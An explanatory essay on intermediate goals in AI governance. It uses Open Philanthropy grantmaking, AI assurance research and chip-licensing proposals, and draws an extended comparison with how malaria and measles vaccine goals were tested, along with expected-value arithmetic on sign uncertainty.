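# Intermediate goals in AI governance: how they differ from high-level goals and specific interventions

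## Three levels: high-level goals, intermediate goals and interventions

An intermediate goal in AI governance lies between a broad aim, such as making it less likely that AI causes human extinction, and a particular action, such as one grant or one bill. One example is getting AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator. This is more specific than the broad aim, but it leaves open who should write the rule, which incidents count as serious, and whether a new law is necessary.

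The term "intermediate goals" spread among funders and researchers who worry about the most extreme risks from AI. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who was in charge of AI governance grants at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that it was difficult to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. The think tank Rethink Priorities later defined the term in its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, for which it had in late 2022 questioned people who know the field.

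### The field and its risks

AI governance, roughly as Muehlhauser uses the term, covers the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions, public and private, that shape how AI affects society. It includes a company's internal rule about when to release a model as well as statutes. Some of the work is research into what good governance would be, and the rest is the practical work of persuading companies and governments to adopt the good ideas and helping them do so.

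Within this field, Muehlhauser focused on transformative AI, meaning software that changes the course of the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition specifies only the size of the effect, so transformative AI need not be generally intelligent, let alone superintelligent. His worst-case example is a small set of narrow systems that automate key parts of nuclear command and control in the United States and Russia and become the main cause of a large unintended nuclear war. He hoped this was very unlikely, but it is a reason to be careful with goals that mention only one kind of software.

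*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) sorts the dangers by how the harm comes about. Misuse occurs when people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, such as by faking video for political disruption. An accident occurs when an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Structural risk, which is less obvious, arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, so that harm follows without misuse or malfunction. The paper's historical example is the European railway system before 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and all at once or not at all. Historians still dispute how much this contributed to the First World War.

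These categories overlap more than you would expect from their labels. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a plain technical accident. Investigators then found the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had disabled the brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

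Commenters on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* also debate this sort of negligence. One reads the post as claiming that much, perhaps most, of the existential risk comes from events that are negligent but not intended, and that these are neither accidents nor misuse. Rohin Shah replies that the word "accident" need not excuse anyone when talking about a product, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

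Existential accident risk here means the risk that AI systems cause an existential catastrophe that nobody intended. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Accidents include catastrophes caused by negligence and exclude only deliberate misuse. This distinction affects the choice of goals, because restricting access to a dangerous model makes sense against misuse but does little about a careful company that misjudges its own system.

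### The definition and its two tests

Rethink Priorities defined an intermediate goal for its respondents as any goal for reducing extreme AI risk that is "more specific and directly actionable than a high-level goal" but less so than a particular intervention. Its example of a high-level goal was "Reduce existential AI accident risk". An intervention is a particular action by a particular actor, such as a grant, a bill or a test programme.

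A goal is more specific when its wording rules out more approaches. The high-level goal of reducing existential accident risk allows for better engineering, slower development, a treaty or a ban. The intermediate goal "obtain methods that give high assurance in advanced AI systems" excludes most of these, but it leaves open whether the methods should come from mathematics, large-scale testing or inspection of a model's internal workings.

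A goal is more directly actionable when an identifiable person or body could start on it sooner, with fewer further decisions. More specific goals are usually more directly actionable, but not always. "Ensure that the first company to build transformative AI has a cautious chief executive" is quite specific, but hardly anyone is in a position to act on it. A funder could start on "Help talented people to enter AI governance" tomorrow by offering scholarships, though the goal is vague about what those people should eventually bring about. The definition requires both specificity and direct actionability, and gives no rule for classifying a goal that meets only one requirement. This probably does not matter much in practice, provided that whoever lists such a goal says which requirement it does not clearly meet.

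An intermediate goal must be intended to reduce extreme risk, but the definition does not require it to succeed. Muehlhauser gives the example of tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might increase it by favouring AI development in states with lower safety standards. He uses the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm on balance. This differs from doubting that anyone can achieve the goal. The remedy is strategic clarity, which means knowing enough about the situation to tell which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. Rethink Priorities considered the shortage of strategic clarity a key bottleneck for the field, and ran the survey partly for that reason.

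### One ladder, from extinction risk to a $15,000 paper

A grant for AI safety research illustrates the three levels. The high-level goal is to reduce existential accident risk. The intermediate goal is to obtain methods that give high assurance in advanced AI systems, meaning well-founded confidence that a system will behave as it should, preferably gained before anyone relies on it. The intervention is the $15,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, to write a paper on the robustness of machine learning models in safety-critical systems.

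The high-level goal is too broad to act on directly, so a legislator, an engineer and a foundation would each have to choose something narrower first. Success is also hard to recognise. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe were 10 per cent and that good governance cut it to 5 per cent. A catastrophe would be unlikely either way, so survival alone would be weak evidence that the governance had worked. This goal serves no higher goal within AI governance. Accepting it requires a value judgement that preventing such a catastrophe deserves a large share of the available money and effort.

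Research funders, standards bodies, AI companies and defence ministries could all start work on the assurance goal, though each would still have to decide on a project. Success would mean that a competent evaluator could apply the assurance methods to an advanced system and say with good reason how likely the system is to fail and under what conditions.

Better assurance methods would reduce existential accident risk only if several assumptions hold. Much of the risk must come from systems that developers release in the mistaken belief that they are safe. The methods must arrive in time and work on the systems that matter, which may be far more capable than any used to develop the methods. Developers must use the methods and hold back systems that do badly. Better assurance must also not lead companies to use AI in so many more dangerous settings that the gain disappears. Each assumption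 could be true, but none is obvious. Muehlhauser named assurance methods, and wider awareness of how hard high assurance is to achieve, as examples of goals he had come to think would help. He declined to give a full list because his expectations were still changing too much.

The grant needed one funder and one researcher. Success in the narrow sense is easy to check, since it requires only that a sound paper exists. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), which appeared in September 2020, begins by explaining why AI is hard to certify. In an ordinary automatic braking system, a designer decides in advance how the car will respond to its radar and its speed, then writes that decision into code that others can review and test. With AI, the designer makes no such explicit decision. The system determines its response during use, after certification.

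Lohn then tested five image-recognition networks on a thousand photographs, which he had blurred, darkened, partly covered or otherwise degraded in ten ways and at ten strengths. Accuracy generally declined gradually, at a rate that varied with the network and the type of damage. His larger point was that even on clean pictures, the best image classifiers of the time made more than one error in a hundred attempts, orders of magnitude worse than certifiers of critical systems normally accept.

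The paper describes the gap that a method for gaining high assurance in advanced AI would have to close, and suggests how certifiers might begin to measure it. It does not contain such a method, and its networks are now outdated. It therefore helps the assurance goal only if a clear description of the gap draws more people to the problem or directs their work better. That seems reasonable to expect of $15,000, though the effect would be very hard to trace afterwards.

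Intermediate goals are easier to assign to specific actors and to check for success than high-level goals, and interventions are easier still. But the link between an action and what people ultimately care about depends on more beliefs at each step from high-level goals to interventions.

### Levels depend on who is acting

The same project can sit at different levels for different actors. Lohn's project was an intervention for the funder but a goal for Lohn, who had to choose networks, photographs and forms of damage to reach it. An aviation regulator might treat high assurance in AI as its highest aim in this area and never ask what higher goal it serves.

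In *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk*, MichaelA (2022) separates high-level goals from the intermediate goals, strategies and policies beneath them. He finds that people work on nuclear weapons with different high-level goals in mind. Some want to prevent nuclear war because of its effects on the long-term future. Others may want skills, contacts and credibility that they can later use on AI. If someone works in nuclear policy only to prepare for work on AI, a career in cybersecurity might serve them just as well.

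Some of the confusion is verbal. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, observes that debates in the field often lack clarity over key terms, and "goal" is easy to use loosely. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) quoted his own earlier sentence about intermediate goals and added "e.g. policy goals". The "e.g." matters because policy goals are only one kind of intermediate goal. Better assurance methods are another, and a laboratory might develop them without any change of policy.

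Lizka (2023) reposted Luke Muehlhauser's full list of twelve ideas on the Effective Altruism Forum as *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*. Two of them are close to the boundary between goal and intervention. One is to track the stocks and movements of cutting-edge chips and to require a licence for anyone who gathers them in large numbers. This is meant to let the government see where someone could train a dangerous model, because developers could otherwise evade other rules by using undeclared computing power. The other is to track and license the development of frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, which is also meant to improve visibility and to give more control over how such models spread.

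Both goals name an instrument, as an intervention would, but neither is detailed enough for an official to carry out. "Track advanced chips", for example, does not specify which chips to track, above what threshold, who keeps the register, or what happens to an owner who stays off it. Muehlhauser wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the twelve ideas in enough detail for immediate implementation. The economist Tyler Cowen criticized the same lack of detail in remarks that a reader copied beneath Lizka's post. Discussing a group of the ideas that includes these two, he said he did not know how strict a standard Muehlhauser intended or who would decide. He could accept some of the proposals in a liberal form, so his support depended on the missing details.

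There is also more than one way to reach each intermediate goal. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal analysis, considers a combined system for tracking and licensing frontier models and critical hardware. A robust version would almost certainly require new legislation, but some of the system's goals might be achievable without it. Another commenter on the forum, MathiasKB, suggested that an informal agreement among a few influential AI companies could have fairly similar results to national legislation.

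A proposal is an intervention if an identified actor could carry it out as written without choosing among substantially different versions, and a goal if several different actions could each fulfil it. By this standard, "track advanced chips" and "license frontier models" are fairly specific intermediate goals, while a bill that names the chips, the agency and the penalties is an intervention. But an official already instructed to set up a chip register will reasonably call the register a goal and the purchase of a database an intervention.

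### Neighbouring terms

A theory of victory is much broader than an intermediate goal. Rethink Priorities defined it as the main high-level plan by which humanity could plausibly manage the development and deployment of transformative AI and reach long-lasting good outcomes. It asked respondents about theories of victory separately from intermediate goals. A theory of victory normally includes several intermediate goals, and the same goal can belong to rival theories. For example, assurance methods would be useful both in a plan where a few cautious companies stay ahead of the rest and in one where governments license every large model.

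*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) is a recent proposal at the level of a plan. It recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term and strengthen themselves in the meantime, which Winter and Bullock call a governance strategy. It may not be a complete theory of victory, but unlike a single goal, it describes how different measures should fit together over time.

A theory of change describes the steps by which an action should lead to a desired outcome. In the assurance case, the theory is that the paper draws attention to the gap, researchers develop methods, developers use them, and fewer unsafe systems go into service. The intermediate goal is one step in that sequence. People can share an intermediate goal but hold different theories of change about it. One person may expect assurance methods to reduce risk because companies will adopt them voluntarily,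 while another may expect companies to ignore them until a regulator requires their use.

Indicators are measurable quantities that people use to judge whether they are meeting a goal. Lohn offers a good set, the safety integrity levels that engineers use for critical systems, which are roughly tolerable failure rates. In aviation they range from one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical. A general industrial standard also gives rates per use for equipment that operates only occasionally, from one failure in ten uses to one in ten thousand. Converting hourly rates into rates per use shows how demanding they are. A classifier that processes ten images a second handles 36 million in a thousand hours, so it must be right about 99.999997 per cent of the time to reach even the lowest aviation level.

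Treating such a number as the goal itself would be a mistake. Lohn points out that developers usually measure reliability on data drawn from the same collection as the training data, while the real world will contain situations unlike either. A company could bring its measured failure rate below the threshold and still have little assurance about how its system would perform in those situations. The American military's system-safety standard also states that historical data cannot serve as the basis for the failure probability of a single software function. Lohn still offers the rates as a rough guide to the size of the problem, which is perhaps the right way to use any indicator at this level.

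### What the middle level is for

A funder could compare Lohn's paper with a very different project by looking at what each did for assurance. Longterm Wiki's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems*, which copies the funder's own description, says that Open Philanthropy also recommended a $540,000 contract with the consultancy WestExec. The contract, which cost 36 times as much as Lohn's grant, paid for a report on how to advance the US Defense Department's policy, process and funding for testing deep learning systems. It would be hopeless to estimate by how many millionths each project reduced the risk of extinction. Comparing their effects on assurance is difficult but possible, because the funder can find out whether the department changed how it tests such systems, or whether researchers took up Lohn's suggestions. To judge whether both sums would have done more good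 in tracking chips, the funder would still have to consider the risk of extinction.

Intermediate goals also allow a division of labour. Muehlhauser described research into which intermediate goals would have a positive effect as one line of grantmaking, and research and advocacy in support of the chosen goals as another. The two need different people. Someone judging whether assurance would reduce existential risk needs a view of how AI is likely to develop and how companies and states will behave, but an engineer can do good work on a test procedure without having thought about extinction.

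An airline regulator who wants fewer crashes, a general who wants weapons that work and a researcher who fears human extinction can all support better assurance methods without agreeing on high-level goals. This matters a good deal for a small field. It seemed to Muehlhauser in 2020 that relatively few people in AI governance shared his focus on transformative AI, and he was willing to fund useful work whether or not the grantee was interested in transformative AI.

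They may still disagree at more specific levels, though. The regulator may be content once there are reliable tests for the narrow systems that aircraft use, while the researcher will think the important part has not begun. MichaelA notes a similar difference over nuclear weapons. People who care mainly about deaths in the near term and people who care mainly about the long-term future both want less nuclear war, but the first group would probably pay less attention to the very unlikely and very extreme scenarios.

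## The comparison with global health

Rethink Priorities gave its respondents two examples of intermediate goals from global health and development: "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines" and "improve literacy rates in Sub-Saharan Africa". Each is narrower than an aim such as saving children's lives, and broader than a single vaccine trial or reading class. The examples make the idea easy to grasp, but they overstate how far people in AI governance can choose and check their goals as health researchers do. Malaria illustrates the difference well because researchers have tested most of the steps between a vaccine and the deaths it should prevent.

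### From malaria deaths to a vaccine order

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization's Q&A page *Malaria vaccines (RTS,S and R21)* (2026). About 438,000 of them were African children. The high-level goal is to reduce these deaths. Better or cheaper vaccines are one of several intermediate goals, since mosquito nets, preventive drugs and prompt treatment also reduce deaths. Interventions that support the vaccine goal include vaccine trials, purchase agreements that lower prices, and delivery programmes.

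WHO has recommended two malaria vaccines, RTS,S in 2021 and R21 in 2023. *Efficacy and safety of RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine* (RTS,S Clinical Trials Partnership, 2015) reported the final results of a randomised trial at 11 centres in seven African countries. Children received three doses and a booster, three doses without the booster, or, in the control group, a different vaccine. The researchers followed the older children, aged 5 to 17 months at the start, for a median of 48 months. Of these, children who had the booster suffered 36 per cent fewer episodes of clinical malaria (malaria that makes a child ill) than the control group, and those who had only the three doses suffered 28 per cent fewer. These percentage reductions are the vaccine's efficacy with and without the booster.

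*Safety and efficacy of malaria vaccine candidate R21/Matrix-M in African children* (2024) reports that R21's efficacy over twelve months was 75 per cent where malaria is seasonal and 68 per cent where it occurs all year. Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant for Lohn's paper on brittle AI, helped fund the trial.

R21 looks about twice as effective on these figures, but they cover different periods, and protection fades over time. Asante, Mathanga and colleagues (2024) note in *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* that RTS,S reduced clinical malaria in the older children by 56 per cent in the first year. The remaining gap could come from differences in the places, the seasons or the vaccines themselves. WHO points out that nobody has tested the two vaccines against each other, and that no evidence so far shows either performing better. Only the "cheaper"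 part of the "better/cheaper" goal is well established so far.

RTS,S costs around $10 a dose, according to Creamer Media (2025). GSK, which developed it with partners, has announced that the price will fall below $5 by 2028. UNICEF and the Serum Institute of India, which manufactures R21, agreed to cut that vaccine's price from $3.90 a dose to $2.99. Ravelo (2025), in *UNICEF, Gavi deal slashes malaria vaccine price to $2.99 per dose*, expected the new price to apply from late 2026 or early 2027. A course of four doses would then cost $11.96.

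That agreement is a clear example of an intervention. Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, backed the deal with an advance payment (UNICEF, 2025). The money came through IFFIm, a finance facility that turns donors' long-term pledges into funds Gavi can spend at once. UNICEF expects the deal to save up to $90 million, enough to buy 30 million more doses and fully vaccinate nearly 7 million more children over five years.

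A vaccine that prevents illness might still not prevent many deaths. In *RTS,S Malaria Vaccine and Increased Mortality in Girls*, Klein, Shann and colleagues (2016) objected that RTS,S worked against clinical malaria but did not reduce overall mortality. A later pilot was large enough to test this. Health authorities in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi introduced the vaccine in 2019 in 79 randomly chosen areas and delayed it in 79 others. About 26,000 local reporters told the evaluators about deaths in their communities, and staff then visited the families to confirm the details.

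Over 46 months, the areas with the vaccine had 74 deaths among children of the right age to have had three doses for every 100 deaths among young children of other ages. The comparison areas had 87. Comparing against the other ages adjusts for the fact that some areas are more dangerous for all children. The evaluators estimated that introducing RTS,S cut deaths from all causes except injury by 13 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of plausible values) from 3 to 23 per cent. Gavi's *Major study confirms impact of the malaria vaccine* describes this as about one death in eight.

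Without the comparison areas, this success would have been very hard to see. Fourteen countries introduced a malaria vaccine for the first time in 2024, yet estimated deaths worldwide rose from 597,000 in 2023 to 610,000, and WHO estimated about 9 million more cases. These increases don't show that the vaccines failed. Asante and colleagues mention insecticide resistance and humanitarian crises among the reasons the global figures had stopped improving after 2015, and nobody knows what the 2024 total would have been without vaccines.

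The main obstacle has also changed. WHO reported that by February 2026 there was enough vaccine to meet demand, but that most of the 25 countries using it were vaccinating fewer children than planned because they were short of money. A third vaccine would do little about that unless it were much cheaper. An intermediate goal can lose much of its value because people have largely achieved it, and a funder who never checks whether the goal still helps prevent deaths may not notice.

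### Enrolment, reading and other tempting measures

The literacy example includes its own measure, the literacy rate. Measuring that rate is expensive because someone has to visit people and ask them to read. A ministry already knows how many children are enrolled in its schools, so enrolment easily replaces literacy, first as an indicator and later as the goal itself.

Suppose a district has 1,000 ten-year-olds. Schools enrol 600 of them, and 40 per cent of those pupils can read a simple passage, which makes 240 readers. When the government abolishes school fees, enrolment rises to 900, but classes become crowded and the share of pupils who can read falls to 25 per cent, which makes 225 readers. An official who looked only at enrolment would see a 50 per cent increase and report that the policy had succeeded, even though fewer children could read.

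A better test is to give each child an unfamiliar passage and ask what it means. Testers also have to find the children who are not at school, because otherwise a school could raise its average by losing its weakest pupils. To evaluate a teaching programme, researchers could choose schools at random to receive new books and teacher training, then compare reading there with reading in the remaining schools. If they tested only how fast pupils name letters, they might reward lessons that drill letters at the expense of understanding. For someone whose aim is higher incomes or better health, reading is only a step towards it, though a much closer one than enrolment.

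This happened in the RTS,S trial. Children who had three doses and no booster had 28 per cent fewer episodes of clinical malaria than the control group. But 169 of them had at least one episode of severe malaria, against 171 in the control group, a reduction of only 1 per cent. That estimate is uncertain, with a range from a 23 per cent increase to a 21 per cent reduction. Among children who also had the booster, the number was 116. Someone who judged the three-dose schedule by clinical malaria alone would have expected a benefit against severe malaria that the trial did not find.

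After that result, the share of children who received the fourth dose seemed to be the key indicator. A 2022 survey in the pilot areas found that 83 per cent of children had received the first dose but only 40 per cent the fourth. Mortality still fell by 13 per cent, which shows that an indicator can understate a programme's success as well as overstate it. The fourth dose may well matter, and WHO still recommends it, but low coverage of it did not mean that the programme was failing.

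### The high-titre measles vaccine

Work towards an intermediate goal can also make the final outcome worse, as happened with one measles vaccine.

Where measles is common, children usually get their first vaccine dose from nine months of age. Younger infants can catch the disease too, but antibodies from their mothers can neutralise an ordinary dose. Researchers therefore tried high-titre vaccines, which contain far more of the live, weakened virus per dose, to immunise infants earlier. This was a very sensible intermediate goal, because measles kills infants.

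*Measles vaccines and non-specific effects on mortality or morbidity* (Fournais, Zimakoff and colleagues, 2025) reviews randomised trials of high-titre and standard measles vaccines in Senegal, Haiti, Sudan and Guinea-Bissau in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Long-term mortality was higher after the high-titre vaccines, especially among girls. WHO discontinued the high-titre vaccines in 1992.

When Fournais and colleagues pooled five trials, children who had received a high-titre vaccine were 1.22 times as likely to die as those who had received a standard one. If 50 of every 1,000 children died after the standard vaccine, about 61 would die after the high-titre vaccine. The confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.46, so the increase could be as small as 2% or as large as 46%. For girls alone the ratio was 1.45, with an interval from 1.06 to 1.99. The reviewers also used trial sequential analysis,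 a stricter method that tests whether there are enough data for a firm conclusion. The result for all children met this standard, but the result for girls did not. The evidence that the vaccine raised mortality is therefore firmer for children overall than for girls alone, although the estimated increase was larger for girls.

WHO was worried about deaths from causes other than measles. A programme that counted only measles cases, or tested only for antibodies, would have missed these deaths and could have recorded a success. The researchers found the harm because they had a control group, followed the children for long enough, and counted deaths from all causes.

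The cause is still in dispute. Fournais and colleagues think it was probably the higher dose of virus. Other researchers have argued for more than 30 years that vaccines have non-specific effects, meaning they affect health beyond protecting against the target disease. They hypothesize that live vaccines, such as the standard measles vaccine, lower overall mortality, while inactivated ones may raise it. Someone who holds this view could see the high-titre deaths as further evidence of non-specific effects, but Fournais and colleagues reject that interpretation.

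The hypothesis began with observational studies in the late 1970s, in which deaths among children vaccinated against measles fell by more than preventing measles could explain. Fournais and colleagues pooled three randomised trials with 21,324 children and found that an extra, early dose of the standard vaccine made no detectable difference to mortality. They think the older studies were probably misleading because healthier and better-off families were more likely to have their children vaccinated, and those children would have done better anyway. Evidence of the deaths was enough for WHO to stop using the high-titre vaccine without settling any of this.

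A similar alarm over RTS,S ended differently. In its main trial, more girls died in the vaccine groups than in the control group, which is what Klein and colleagues were warning about. Among the older children, 21 of those vaccinated also developed meningitis, compared with one in the control group, which was half the size. The pilot's designers made it large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting these dangers if they were as great as the trial suggested. After two years, Asante and colleagues found no excess of meningitis, and the vaccine's effect on mortality was similar in girls and boys. If the evaluators had been unable to run another large study, governments would have had to choose between using a vaccine that might kill girls and giving up one that prevents about one in eight child deaths.

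### Why existential risk allows no such test

The mortality result for the malaria vaccine RTS,S is based on 11,728 deaths among children old enough to have had three doses. Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe from AI, and if one happened, there might be no survivors to record it.

Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were the same every year, ten quiet years would be compatible, by the usual 95 per cent standard, with an annual risk as high as 26 per cent, because the world would still avoid a catastrophe for ten years about one time in twenty. The risk is also unlikely to stay the same, because the systems change from year to year, so even this weak limit does not apply to future systems.

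Researchers also could not run a trial. For a measure that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent, they would need about 430 worlds with the measure and 430 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by ordinary statistical standards. They could not compare countries instead, because an existential catastrophe would by definition leave no country unaffected to serve as a control.

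Trials are possible further down the chain. Researchers can plant faults in AI systems and see whether an assurance method finds them, and a regulator can count ordinary accidents before and after a new rule. Neither can test whether fewer ordinary accidents mean a lower chance of extinction, which depends on whether small and large failures have the same causes. In the RTS,S trial, three doses reduced clinical malaria without clearly reducing severe malaria, even though both are degrees of the same disease, caused by the same parasite in the same children. Inferences from chatbot faults to the loss of human control over the world call for at least as much caution.

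Trials can also take a long time. The main RTS,S trial enrolled its first children in March 2009, WHO recommended the vaccine in October 2021, and the full mortality results of the pilot appeared in May 2026. Seventeen years is tolerable when the disease changes little in that time. The image classifiers that Lohn tested in 2020 are already outdated, and a trial of similar length in AI governance would probably produce results about systems that no one used any more.

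In AI governance, the most serious loss for a funder is any confident figure for cost per outcome. For the malaria vaccine R21, a rough figure is easy to calculate. Three doses at the new price cost $8.97 per child. At the trial's seasonal sites, vaccinating 1,000 children prevented about 868 cases in a year, so the vaccine cost about $10 for each case prevented. At the sites with malaria all year, it prevented about 296 cases, at about $30 each. Efficacy was nearly the same in both settings, so the difference comes mostly from how much malaria there was to prevent. These figures leave out the cost of delivery and any protection after the first year, but a funder could add both, and could already see that the vaccine prevented more cases per dollar at the seasonal sites.

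The same calculation for an AI governance grant would need the probability of a catastrophe, how much of that probability achieving the goal would remove, and the grant's contribution to achieving it. Nobody has measured any of these. Even if each guess were within a factor of three of the truth, the highest possible answer would be more than 700 times the lowest. The calculation can help people find out where they disagree, but it cannot rank two grants unless the gap between them is enormous. A funder used to malaria figures may easily trust it too much.

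### What AI governance can borrow

Keeping the levels apart does not require a trial. WHO can identify money as the obstacle in malaria because it looks separately at whether the vaccines work, whether factories can supply them and whether countries can pay for them. Someone working on AI assurance can likewise look separately at whether good methods exist and whether companies use them. If good methods existed but no company used them, a grant to invent more would help about as little as a grant to develop a third malaria vaccine sold at the old price.

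The literacy example suggests looking for indicators that are hard to improve without improving what they are meant to measure. The number of AI companies with a written safety policy is like school enrolment, because a company can publish a policy and change nothing else. The share of deliberately planted faults that a company's testers find is more like a reading test. This measure can also be gamed, particularly if the testers learn what kinds of fault to expect, so an evaluator would have to vary them.

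AI regulators can learn from the measles case to look for harm beyond the outcome a policy targets. Researchers who wanted to reduce measles counted deaths from every cause. For a rule that makes AI developers report serious incidents, the obvious indicator is the number of reports, but companies might investigate less because they would have to report whatever they found. A regulator who anticipated this could ask engineers in confidence, or compare the reports with problems outside researchers had found independently. It would also help to decide in advance what finding would be bad enough to drop the rule. The evaluators of RTS,S worked out how large a danger they were looking for before the results came in, and AI regulators could do the same for effects they can observe.

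Studies of AI companies could easily repeat the mistake that Fournais and colleagues suspect in the early measles studies. Cautious companies will probably adopt a new assurance method first, and they would probably have had fewer accidents than others even without it. Simply comparing them with companies that did not adopt the method would therefore make it look more effective than it is. For ordinary accidents, a regulator could in principle avoid this by introducing a requirement in random order, as the three African governments did with the vaccine. That might work for the many firms that merely use AI. It would reveal very little about developers of frontier models, because there are far fewer of them than the 158 areas that the malaria pilot divided into two groups.

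## Would reaching the goal reduce the risk?

A funder considering an intermediate goal has to ask whether anyone can achieve it and whether achieving it would serve the high-level goal of reducing the risk. The evaluators of the malaria vaccine could test its effect on the high-level goal by counting deaths. In AI governance there is nothing comparable to count, so a funder may still doubt that an intermediate goal would reduce the risk, even when it is plainly achievable.

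Doubt about whether a goal can be achieved affects a funding decision differently from doubt about whether achieving it would help. If achieving the goal would certainly help, a low chance of success reduces the expected benefit but never makes it negative, and a more skilful grantee always increases it. If achieving the goal would do harm, a more skilful grantee makes things worse by making success more likely.

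Pursuing a goal can also do harm even if nobody achieves it. One of Muehlhauser's twelve policy ideas from 2023 was to require security features on advanced chips. In remarks copied beneath Lizka's repost, Tyler Cowen objected that this would drive a lot of activity underground, and that merely proposing it would damage the reputation of effective altruism, the charitable movement that many of the field's funders belong to.

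### The arithmetic of sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser showed in 2020 what sign uncertainty costs by comparing two imaginary grants of $1 million each. The safe grant has a 60 per cent chance of achieving roughly nothing and a 40 per cent chance of creating 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. The risky grant has the same 40 per cent chance of creating 100 units, but also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, and a 40 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is

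0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The risky grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, yet it is worth only half as much as the safe one. Halving the safe grant's chance of success, from 40 to 20 per cent, would cost the funder exactly as much.

Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Muehlhauser argued that this approach can tolerate more grants that achieve nothing than grants that do harm.

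More generally, if a grant has a chance p of a gain G and a chance q of a harm H, its expected value is pG − qH, which is negative when q/p exceeds G/H. For the risky grant, q/p is one half and G/H is one, so the expected value is positive. If the possible harm were 200 units, the expected value would be zero. At 300 units it would be −20, even though success would still be twice as likely as harm. A funder who believes that a goal will probably help therefore also needs to consider how large the possible harm is relative to the gain.

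A funder with a minimum standard will reject some goals whose expected value is still well above zero. With a limit of $40,000 per unit, for example, the safe grant would pass and the risky one would fail. Muehlhauser wrote that sign uncertainty (not knowing whether a goal would do more good than harm) was often enough to stop his team prioritising a goal. He had encountered it more often in AI governance than in grants for technical research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

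### What it is worth to learn the sign

Suppose the funder could do research to find out for certain, before making the risky grant, whether it would do harm. One time in five, the research would find harm and the funder would keep the money. Otherwise, the funder would make the grant with no chance of harm. The expected value would rise from 20 units to 40. If the research were free, average spending would fall to $800,000, or $20,000 per unit, which is cheaper than the safe grant.

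If the funder can buy benefits elsewhere at $25,000 a unit, 40 units are worth $1 million. Subtracting the $800,000 leaves up to $200,000 for research into whether reaching the goal would reduce or increase the risk. That figure is for a single grant, and the same finding would help with every later grant towards the same goal.

Real studies also make mistakes. Suppose a study correctly identifies whether a grant is helpful or harmful four times out of five. A funder who acted on its results would expect 32 units of gain and 4 of harm, for a net gain of 28. If the study were right less than two times out of three, it would be worthless (leaving aside the money saved by not making the grant), because the funder should make the grant whatever the result. Even if the study indicated harm, the grant's expected gain would still exceed its expected harm.

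This helps explain why Muehlhauser's team funded research into which intermediate goals would help, including through grants to GovAI, a research group then at Oxford University. He did not expect such research to remove all doubt. He thought each piece of work he listed as probably helpful had improved the odds only very slightly, and he was usually still somewhat unsure whether it had helped or done harm.

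### Regulation, acceleration and a change of mind

Muehlhauser gave two examples of goals for which he did not know whether success would reduce or increase the risk. One was tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. It could help if a law required testing that led developers to find dangerous faults earlier and put fewer dangerous systems into service. It could do harm if stricter rules slowed American and European developers so much that a developer in a less careful and less cooperative country built transformative AI first. That harm would not happen if the rules delayed developers only slightly, if their rivals were far behind, or if those rivals were just as careful. But the testing would not help if it missed the faults that matter.

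His other example was speeding up AI development in general. This could bring faster economic growth, which could make politics more positive-sum, with more groups able to gain at once. Countries might then find it easier to cooperate over AI. But faster development would also leave less time to develop, test and introduce the technical and governance solutions that transformative AI requires. The growth argument seems weaker, because growth would have to improve international politics before transformative AI arrived, while the loss of time would be immediate.

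By April 2023 Muehlhauser had changed his mind about whether a related goal, "US boosting", would help. He used the term for measures such as subsidies for semiconductor factories and funding for AI research. In a footnote to the list that Lizka reposted, he wrote that he had been weakly in favour of these measures a year earlier. Recent analyses had since led him to expect, again weakly, that they would do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind back.

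He thought increasing high-skill immigration might be an exception, because it moves talent between countries instead of creating more of it. That could strengthen the United States without speeding up AI worldwide. But he was unsure, since skilled workers might advance AI faster in America than they would have elsewhere. He also warned that government funding for safety research could advance AI capabilities faster than safety methods if the terms were too loose.

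Cowen teased him for proposing so many regulations while leaving existing government support for AI alone. He had a point, because if new subsidies do harm, the existing ones probably do too. Still, a weak expectation of harm is little reason to campaign to abolish them.

### The case for slowing down

In the same footnote, Muehlhauser gave low priority to regulation that would only slow AI. He thought creating the ability to slow progress later, during the most dangerous period, was more important than slowing it in 2023. Some measures that would slow it immediately, such as changing copyright law to restrict training data, would do little to create that ability.

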